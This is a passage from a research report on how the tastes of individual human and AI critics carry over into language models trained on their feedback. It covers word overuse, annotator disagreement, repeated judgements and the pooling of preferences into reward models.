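| Separate fine-tuning for each person | 0.845 | 0.909 |
| Separate fine-tuning, then CAPO | 0.867 | 0.924 |

Fine-tuning on 250 to 280 of a person's explanations clearly beat describing the person in a prompt. The gap was much smaller on the paraphrase task, where the annotators had stronger habits (one gave low scores 59% of the time, another gave high scores 79% of the time). On that task, Qwen reached 0.947 with a profile and examples and 0.929 with fine-tuning.

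CAPO, short for cross-annotator preference optimisation, is the researchers' own method. It applies DPO to pairs of explanations of the same item. The preferred one is by the person the model should imitate, and the rejected one is by another annotator who gave the same judgement (or, for paraphrases, a score at most one point away). With Ruth as the target and Owen as the contrast, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\big[\rho(z_{\text{Ruth}}) - \rho(z_{\text{Owen}})\big]\Big)$$

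where $z$ is a judgement with its explanation and $\rho(z)$ is DPO's log-ratio of new to old probability. Neither explanation is wrong. If Ruth and Owen both noticed the wrong date, CAPO would still make Ruth's "It was the 14th" more probable and Owen's full sentence less so. Ordinary preference training tries to learn $q$ and picks up some $d_i$ on the way. CAPO matches the judgements so that $q$ roughly cancels, and trains on what is left.

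CAPO improved only slightly on fine-tuning, and the gain was more reliable for paraphrases than for the MNLI-style task. Single outputs also remained hard to attribute to an annotator. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to match one Qwen output from the MNLI-style task to one of the four annotators, it chose the intended one 32.8% of the time after CAPO, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers also checked whether the imitations overdo it. If $C$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to Ruth, the imitation score is

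$$\frac{C(\text{imitations of Ruth}) - C(\text{imitations of the others})}{C(\text{Ruth's own text}) - C(\text{imitations of the others})}$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.95 for Ruth's own text and 0.05 for imitations of the others. Imitations of Ruth with a $C$ of 0.90 then score 0.94, and those with a $C$ of 0.98 score 1.03. A score above 1 means that the imitation is easier to recognise than the person's own text, as a caricature is. The highest average in the main results was 0.995. A user like Ruth, who likes short summaries but not ones as terse as telegrams, would presumably not want a caricature from an assistant she trained herself.

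In the table's third row, a single shared model learned from all four people's explanations and received the ID of the person to imitate, yet its outputs were barely more recognisable than chance. The researchers suggest that it learned an average of the four and made little use of the IDs. So pooled training doesn't necessarily preserve each person's habits, at least with about a thousand explanations and a model this small. But the average could still differ from what users want, and with only four annotators, one person's strong habit would shift it noticeably.

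### Annotators' words in everyone's model

Words such as "delve" are the best-known candidates for a habit that spread from annotators to everyone. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT used far more than scientists did, and whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped since 2020 without an obvious reason. They found no evidence that the words were especially common in likely training texts. The words also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from annotators in Nigeria. An experiment on whether people prefer abstracts with these words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

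Juzek and Ward's second attempt, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), is more informative. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had each write the rest. One was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had also gone through preference training. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of these more often than the scientists had in their own second halves.

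Instruct had also gone through instruction and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people like the words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of the words it contained, giving more weight to the words that had increased most. They dropped versions with notorious words like "delve" and picked 30 pairs that differed greatly in score but little in length. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators. Nearly half failed the checks on attention and reading speed, which left 213 people and 4,039 choices.

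These people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward's main test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 1%. But the test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to twenty of them and everyone read the same 30 pairs. Their regression does allow for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That leaves 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which isn't strong evidence of any preference. (The regression comes with a tiny p-value because it compares the preference with zero, not with 50%.)

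Even if the preference is real, it is small. Juzek and Ward propose that training amplifies it, and the mathematics supports them up to a point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.524/0.476) = 0.096$. A model that fits this difference exactly through DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred version by

$$\exp(0.096/\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value CAPO uses, that is a factor of 2.6. So a preference too slight for anyone to notice could more than double how often a style appears. But "nuanced" became 84 times as frequent, and in the pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Perhaps the word had become conspicuous, as Juzek and Ward suggest, and earlier annotators liked it better. Their experiment can't show whether this happened, and it can't rule out that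 people responded to another feature of the high-scoring versions, such as sentence structure.

The evidence for longer constructions is weaker. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted phrases like "not X but Y" in text by three Claude models. The models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people, but used them far less than people did in informal answers to questions. Boggia thinks preference training is probably the main cause but says this is an inference, because the measurements don't include a model from before such training.

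If most annotators like "underscore", the word belongs to $q$ for annotators, even if it irritates the people who use the model. Collecting more feedback from the same kind of annotator wouldn't correct this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that found a similar bias, in which annotators favoured answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. A reward model could learn those annotators' preferences perfectly and still push the language model towards conventional prose.

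Reward models may also exaggerate people's leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred structured answers, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, and that their preferences on vague and jargon-filled answers differed from people's in more than half of cases. The researchers looked for the source of these biases in reward models' training data.

### When the researchers are the critics

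Critics' habits can also matter before fine-tuning starts. Scheurer and colleagues' first selection method kept the refinement whose embedding was closest to the critique's. This suited the researchers' own critiques because they often described the ideal summary. With the hired annotators' critiques, the chosen refinement beat a random one only 48.3% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points.

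The researchers had built a feature of their own critiques into the method, whether the failure came from the annotators' diversity or from their different instructions. This differs from a model absorbing a critic's taste, but it suggests that a method that works for one small group of critics may fail for another.

### People who gave no feedback

The best evidence against the worry comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that learned from the feedback of about 40 contractors. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people who had contributed nothing to the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the contractors did.

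The researchers ran a similar test on the reward model. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The models predicted 72.4% of choices in the training groups and 69.6% in the held-out group. Random guessing would give 50%, so about seven eighths of the advantage over chance carried over to new people. Much less would have carried over if the models had mostly learned individual tastes.

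That is a far smaller loss than Geva and colleagues found on OpenBookQA. One likely reason is that InstructGPT's contractors compared outputs, while the OpenBookQA workers wrote text. A comparison contains none of the feedback giver's wording, so there is one less way to tell people apart. Learning from critiques could produce a loss between the two, but nobody seems to have published the five-group test for a model that does this.

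The test would also have missed any taste that the whole workforce shared, because the held-out people came from the same vendors as the contractors. If everyone in that workforce had liked "underscore", the held-out people would have liked it too. To detect a shared taste, a developer has to hold out a whole population, for example by training on contractors' choices and testing on users'.

### What AI critics pass on

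Developers increasingly replace human feedback givers with AI ones, which have habits of their own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a small model, which they call students, each to imitate one of the three. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

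If a teacher's habits survive in its student, the teacher should rate that student higher than another judge does. For each student, Li and colleagues compute

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

where $W_{\text{own}}$ is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate when the other student's teacher does. The leakage score is the average over the two students. With Mistral-7B as the small model, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If the bias is the same on both sides, each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins, and the other teacher gives that student only 38%. LLaMA and Gemini scored 16.4%, but GPT-4o and LLaMA scored about zero, so not every pair of critics differs in this way.

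The teachers could not reliably pick out their own students' answers, but a BERT classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. So the answers had kept recognisable features, which the teachers favoured without being able to identify their source. Much of this bias came from style. In a later run with a newer Gemini as a judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the bias score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their wording cut it to 11.2%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and larger on writing tasks, which depend more on taste.

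Students evidently pick up much less of a teacher from its choices between answers than from answers it writes. In another version of the experiment, the students first learned from answers by people and then, through DPO, from each teacher's choices between pairs of answers. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, or roughly 53% of wins against 47%. A version with no training scored −2.7%, so 5.2% may not be far from noise.

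In ILF, the fine-tuned model imitates a refinement that another model wrote. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the refining model's prose style could pass into the final model more readily than Ruth's taste. Nobody has measured the two side by side, and a developer who finds odd habits in a model trained on human critiques shouldn't assume that the habits came from the humans.

An AI critic's habits also don't necessarily come from people's feedback. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which AI judges seemed to prefer their own text but actually preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge.

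### Changing only the critic

No published experiment seems to hold the quality of the feedback fixed and vary only the human critic. The DPO version of Li and colleagues' experiment has the right basic design, since the two teachers apparently judged the same pairs of answers. But the teachers were AI models, they chose between answers without writing critiques, and one may have judged better than the other.

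The closest experiment with human raters compared groups rather than individuals. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender, all from a common pool of 1,761 answers. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

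So who gives the feedback can change the resulting model, even with a common pool of outputs. The result is weaker evidence about individual critics, partly because participants gave ratings rather than critiques. Each participant also rated only five answers, and an answer had about three raters on average, so two groups often rated different answers from the pool. People within a group also disagreed a lot, with agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

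In the missing experiment, Ruth and Owen could critique the same 1,000 summaries without seeing each other's comments. The researchers keep only the summaries in which both found the same factual errors, so that the critiques differ in taste, values and wording but not in accuracy. Then they train two copies of one model, one on Ruth's critiques and one on Owen's, with the same refining model and settings. Both copies summarise new texts, and Ruth and Owen choose between the summaries without knowing which copy wrote which.

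Li and colleagues' leakage score could be used to measure the result. If the copies had learned only shared quality, Ruth and Owen would have no reason to favour their own, and the score would be close to zero. If Ruth and Owen each chose their own copy's summaries 60% of the time, the score would be 20%. That would be a warning if the model were shared, but a sign that the training works if it were a personal assistant. A panel of other people should also compare the summaries. If the panel clearly preferred one copy, that copy's critic may just have given better feedback.

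The design needs a second set of critiques from Ruth, written some weeks later, and another copy of the model trained on them. Ruth's two copies will differ a little because of random error and chance in training, so the difference between Ruth's copy and Owen's would count as idiosyncrasy only if it were larger. As a second control, to isolate wording, an editor could rewrite Ruth's critiques in Owen's full sentences without changing what she asks for. If a model trained on the rewritten critiques behaved differently, her phrasing alone would have had an effect.

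Existing data can supply part of this. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two collections, PRISM and Community, in which users' preferences sometimes come with written feedback. PRISM's feedback refers to a whole conversation, so it is hard to connect to any one output. Community's feedback refers to a particular pair of answers, which would suit the experiment better. Collecting new critiques is slow but feasible. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed about three minutes per critique. At that rate, one person would need about 50 hours to write 1,000 critiques, and another 50 for the repeat round.

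## How much do feedback givers disagree, and how much of it lasts?

A second round of critiques from Ruth would show how consistent her judgements are. Few preference datasets contain repeat judgements by the same person, but several show how much people agree with each other, and that agreement is often only modest. The developer of a shared model can reduce random error by collecting more judgements, but lasting differences between people will remain however many take part. The developer of a personal assistant also needs to distinguish random error from lasting differences.

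### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same judgement. It can look impressive when people would often agree by luck. Suppose Ruth and Owen compare 100 pairs of summaries and pick the same one 70 times. If each picks the first summary half the time, chance alone would produce 50 matches. If each picks the first summary 80% of the time, chance would produce 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and 70 is hardly better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

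$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Ruth and Owen's kappa is 0.40 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

When raters use a graded scale, a weighted kappa counts near misses as smaller disagreements. The quadratic version squares the distance between two ratings, so on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a disagreement between the two ends counts sixteen times as much as one between neighbouring steps.

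*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this statistic for two collections of judgements on chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. Kappa was 0.268, which means that the average squared distance between two annotators' ratings was only 27% smaller than expected by chance. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the answers in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers treated the difference between two answers' scores as a preference. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389.

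Some tasks produce much better agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 text-annotation studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles any number of annotators. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven. Agreement on chatbot answers resembles that of the less reliable group, as far as different statistics can be compared.

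Zhang and colleagues also counted disputed pairs, in which annotators disagreed about the better answer and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Such counts depend on how many people judge each pair. If four people each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs, while two such people will disagree on 18%. So a high share of disputed pairs doesn't by itself show that people want different things.

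### Four causes of disagreement

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree or several options are correct. Critics of the library summary could disagree for similar reasons. Ruth might make an error by misreading the date. The task might be ambiguous, so that Ines expects a summary to contain an opinion because nobody told her otherwise. Ruth and Owen might find two summaries equally acceptable and choose differently only because the form required a choice. Or Ruth might want brevity and Owen warmth every time they are asked. Only this last case is a lasting difference of taste or value.

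Zhang and colleagues looked for causes by reading 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

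MultiPref also contained disagreements over refusals, including 20% in which both answers refused the request but in different ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did or whether they would choose the same way again. In one pair, the answers to a question about gold and silver necklaces had 356 and 53 words. An annotator who clicked at random could easily have produced what looked like a disagreement about length. The table is useful for showing what people could have disagreed about, but it can't show that their tastes last.

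Going back to the same annotators gives better evidence. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explain their labels. They later judged their own and each other's explanations. A label that its annotator later rejects is probably an error, while one the annotator still accepts may be a defensible reading.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed these judgements using two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the model implied an error rate of about 18% for a typical annotator, and error rates varied more between sentences than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When an error meant a label that the annotator rejected two months later, the rate was about 7%, and error rates varied a great deal between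 annotators (1.19) but hardly at all between sentences (0.05).

Many departures from the consensus were therefore probably interpretations that the annotators still accepted. But with only four annotators, the 7% could be anything from 2% to 21%. It's also easier to accept your old reasoning than to reach the same judgement again from scratch, so the second definition may miss some random error.

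### When several answers are acceptable

Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that training on one winning answer can discard others that are just as valid. They showed 20 Malaysians locally relevant prompts with three answers each and let them accept as many answers as they liked. The final data has 107 prompts, each judged by three people.

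In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer. Ordinary comparisons don't record this because raters must pick a single answer. Three people who each find all three answers acceptable may well pick different ones and appear to have different tastes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate a rater's errors from the effects of forcing a single choice.

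Chua and colleagues' main result is that 79% of prompts had at least two answers that a majority accepted. It is less informative than it sounds. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had done so entirely at random, the chance of at least two out of three people accepting a given answer would have been

$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

By the same calculation, about 80% of prompts would then have had at least two such answers. The 79% could therefore reflect how readily people accepted answers, even if they didn't agree at all about which ones to accept. The 70% doesn't have this problem, because it describes what individual people accepted. It suggests that a personal assistant should be careful about inferring a taste from every choice, since the user might have been content with either answer.

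### Reward models and disputed pairs

Reward models' scores don't seem to reflect which pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority's choices and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. If the models had learned where people disagree, they should have scored the two answers in a disputed pair close together. The gaps between scores were instead similar to those in pairs where annotators agreed.

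The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strong preferences on both sides gets a smaller lead than a randomly chosen pair without them. A value of 0.5 means the leads carry no information about disagreement. The MultiPref model scored 0.458 and the HelpSteer2 model 0.482.

Training on every annotator's vote didn't make the reward model better at identifying where people disagree. On MultiPref, its AUROC for this task fell slightly, to 0.438. The model only became less confident in general, with its average confidence in agreed pairs falling from 79% to 67%. Reinforcement learning could then push a shared model towards a contested style about as firmly as towards an undisputed correction.

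### Asking the same person twice

In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who first rated an answer as much better chose it again 74% of the time. In some of the other 26% of cases, they may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. The researchers decided to test their models only on these "much better" ratings because people repeated their slight preferences so unreliably.

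In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on a moral question. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed all attention checks.

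Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Someone who departs from their usual answer with probability $e$ gives matching answers on two occasions with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

This is 89% when $e$ is 6% and 68% when $e$ is 20%. So people repeated their hardest kidney choices about as often as their choices between chatbot answers, which matched 68% of the time overall. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design with fewer people and up to ten sessions.

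Not all the changes were random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired, in which case an assistant should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they believed, in which case it should learn from their later choices. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need people's reasons, which is a reason to collect critiques.

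Instability also limits what a personal model can learn. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and apparent priorities were both unstable than for people who were stable in both.

People seem to be more consistent when they describe a text than when they say what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Repeat tests can overstate stability if people remember their first answer, but *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory contributed little to repeated ratings of images.

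As with the ratings of faces, measuring how much disagreement lasts takes both kinds of agreement on the same items. If $S$ is how often people agree with themselves and $B$ how often they agree with each other, the lasting share of the disagreement is

$$\frac{S-B}{1-B}$$

Suppose two people disagree on 35% of comparisons, and each disagrees with their own earlier choice on 20%. Then only 15 of the 35 points, or 43% of their disagreement, are lasting differences. Zhang and colleagues report how often people agree with each other, but not how often they agree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes repeated judgments, but its participants judged answers to their own questions, so their choices can't be compared with anyone else's. Combining figures from the two papers would mix different people, answers and tasks.

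### Was there a preference in the first place?

Some responses may not reflect any preference the person held before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. They call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If Ruth has no view about a summary, there is no $d_i$ to learn for that summary, and modelling her separately would only preserve noise.

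In PRISM, a user wrote "Hello", a model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs, or 20%.

The 20% comes from an imperfect repeat test, since only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model. A robustness check on about 44,000 pairs found a rate of 55%. Those pairs appear to match on prompts but not on answers, because the rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. PRISM contains several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these apparent inconsistencies may be preferences for one answer over another.

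Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 strict repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, and they acknowledge that the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally. The classification also depended on whether they could imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so inconsistent ratings of a greeting were almost certain to count as non-attitudes.

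Repeat rates can't easily settle the matter either. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would arise if 64% of judgements were coin-flips and the rest never changed, but also if everyone had a mild preference on every pair and followed it 80% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because all three answers would match in 52% of cases under either explanation. Four answers would all match in 44% of cases under the first explanation and 41% under the second, but detecting that difference would take a large study.

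The kidney comparisons offer a better test. People with no preferences should change their answers equally often on easy and hard comparisons. Keswani and colleagues' participants changed their answers much less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, so most of them evidently had some priorities, even if those priorities didn't settle the close cases.

There is also good evidence that wording affects judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed harm ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated requests to an AI model. One dangerous request about a nuclear reactor appeared in two versions that the researchers considered equivalent. One version had an average harm rating of 80 out of 100 and the other 65, and 24% of people rated the two more than 30 points apart. Only 5% rated two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives that far apart. The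 argument therefore holds for some feedback, but nobody has established how much.

### A scoring example

A small invented case separates the parts of a rating. Two critics score a short answer and a long one, each on two occasions:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 6.5 |
| Critic B | 5, 3 | 7, 7 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both answers average 6, so for these two critics neither has more shared quality. A's average is one point higher than B's, so A is more lenient. If leniency were their only difference, A would give both answers 6.5 and B would give both 5.5. But A gives the short answer 1.5 points more than that and the long answer 1.5 points less, and B does the reverse, averaging 4 for the short answer and 7 for the long one. These departures are the critic-by-answer effect. B's two scores for the short answer also differ by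 2 points, which is random error.

If the critics' average scores determined their choices in a comparison, the short answer's lead over the long one would be

$$\text{A: } (6 + 0.5 + 1.5) - (6 + 0.5 - 1.5) = 3$$

$$\text{B: } (6 - 0.5 - 1.5) - (6 - 0.5 + 1.5) = -3$$

Leniency cancels out when a critic compares two answers, as Liu and colleagues would predict. But the critic-by-answer effect counts twice, once for each answer, and leads critics to make opposite choices between two answers with the same average score. The comparison would also hide B's inconsistency, because B scores the long answer higher both times.

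Without the repeats, the critic-by-answer effect would include B's error, and would be 1.25 points using only the first round or 1.75 using only the second. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* splits image ratings in a similar way, with extra terms for images that people rated more than once.

### One critic per item

Suppose that A scores only the short answer and B only the long one. The short answer wins by 8 to 7. If they swap, the long answer wins by 5 to 4 (using B's average score for the short answer). Whichever answer A judges comes out one point ahead, entirely because A is more lenient than B.

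A comparison would remove the effect of A's leniency but not of A's taste. If only A compares the answers, the short one will be rated better, and we can't tell from the data whether other people would agree. In the report's formula, adding any amount to $q$ and subtracting it from $d_i$ would leave every observed rating unchanged. More judgements from A would reduce the random error but would not solve this problem.

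Developers can learn more by assuming that people judge similar items in similar ways. If many critics each judge different summaries, developers can estimate how much people like short summaries on average and how far A departs from that. But the critics need comparable items. If Ruth saw only library notices and Owen only court reports, a low average from Ruth could mean that she was strict or that the model summarised notices badly. Telling these apart matters mainly for a shared model, since Ruth's own assistant needs $q$ and her $d_i$ together.

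The direct solution is to have several identifiable people judge the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and annotators explained 44% of their comparisons in writing. Zhang and colleagues also released the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously available only in combined form. With this overlap, researchers can separate the quality that annotators agree on from each person's departures, but unless the same person judges an item more than once, those departures still include random error.

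Even with perfect data, shared quality would depend on the population of critics. If we add a critic C who gives the same scores as A, the short answer averages 6.67 and the long one 5.67, so brevity becomes part of shared quality. A's critic-by-answer effect shrinks from 1.5 to 1 and B's grows from 1.5 to 2, although neither critic has changed a score. A developer who wants to remove idiosyncrasies from a shared model therefore has to decide first which population's average counts as normal.

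### Can demographics predict a person's judgements?

If differences in taste and value followed age, politics or ethnicity, a developer could predict them without collecting much feedback from each person. Group membership does help predict people's answers to some questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, but support for the privileges rose to 73% among Malay respondents, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment.

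Guessing that a Malay respondent supports the privileges would thus be wrong 27% of the time, even though the question is about ethnicity itself, where one would expect ethnicity to matter most. Ethnicity is presumably a much worse predictor of whether someone wants a shorter summary.

Two groups can have clearly different average ratings even when group membership explains little of the variation between people. If two equally large groups differ in their average rating by half a standard deviation of the ratings within each group, membership explains only about 6% of that variation. This helps explain how Ali and colleagues could find differences between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings even though people within the same group often disagreed. Training on many ratings averages out much of the variation within a group, but the difference between the groups remains.

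Demographics don't seem to identify unreliable feedback givers either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people's harm ratings were, so a developer can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. That result concerns reliability, not the content of people's judgements. Demographics are still useful for checking whether a shared model's annotators resemble the people who will use it. A few of the user's own critiques, repeated over time, would probably be a better guide for a personal assistant.

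## What happens when everyone's feedback is pooled?

Developers of shared models rarely try to predict each annotator's taste. Most of them use pooled training, which puts everyone's feedback into one dataset, doesn't record who gave it, and fits a single model to the result. (A personal assistant has only one user's feedback to pool, which averages out the user's random error but leaves the user's tastes in place.)

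The simplest way to pool comparisons is a majority vote. Several people compare the same two outputs, and the developer keeps the majority's choice. This works well against random error. If five annotators each independently pick the better summary 80% of the time, the majority picks it 94% of the time. But voting also treats lasting differences in preference as errors. Suppose 60% of people prefer short summaries and 40% prefer long ones. A panel of five will choose the short summary 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 will choose it 98% of the time, so the minority's preference almost disappears from the data as the panel grows.

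Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to all the individual choices preserves more. The fitted model predicts that the short summary wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. As Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, point out, training pulls the predicted probability towards the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. (Written critiques have no such average, so combining them takes other methods.)

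### The case for pooling

Suppose one summary scores 1 point higher than another on shared quality, and an individual annotator's taste typically shifts that gap by 2 points in either direction. That taste will then reverse the order about 31% of the time. If 100 people with independent tastes score both summaries, the typical shift in their average is only $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ points, so a reversal is very unlikely.

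*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a similar result for comparisons, which don't supply scores to average. A person's utility for an answer is how much that person values it. If the personal part of utility varies independently from answer to answer, with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the quirks cancel and a pooled reward ranks answers by their average utility.

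Pooling also provides enough data to train a reward model. One person's handful of PRISM conversations can't train one from scratch, but a thousand such people provide thousands of examples. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to model training, notes that a reward model also has to handle new answers, new prompts and new people. When the developer knows nothing about a new user, the population's win rate is the best available prediction of what that user will prefer. InstructGPT's reward models kept most of their accuracy when predicting the choices of contractors whose feedback wasn't used in training, though this is an easier test than pleasing real users.

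### Tastes that most people share

Pooling removes only differences from the average, so a taste that most annotators share stays in the reward, however many of them take part.

Length is the usual example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a "consistent but modest" length bias in human preferences, too weak by itself to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Training can enlarge such a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, further training on examples built to counteract reward models' biases reduced the average mismatch between the models and people by 6.9%.

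Not all reward models favor longer answers, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for length. One of these models, from AllenAI, succeeded 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% of the time when it was wordy.

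Correcting a shared bias can also create a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty had neither effect. The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that replaced the old bias with another. Developers therefore have to check what the model writes after training for other biases as well as the one they meant to fix. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a new bias.

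### A mild majority and a strong minority

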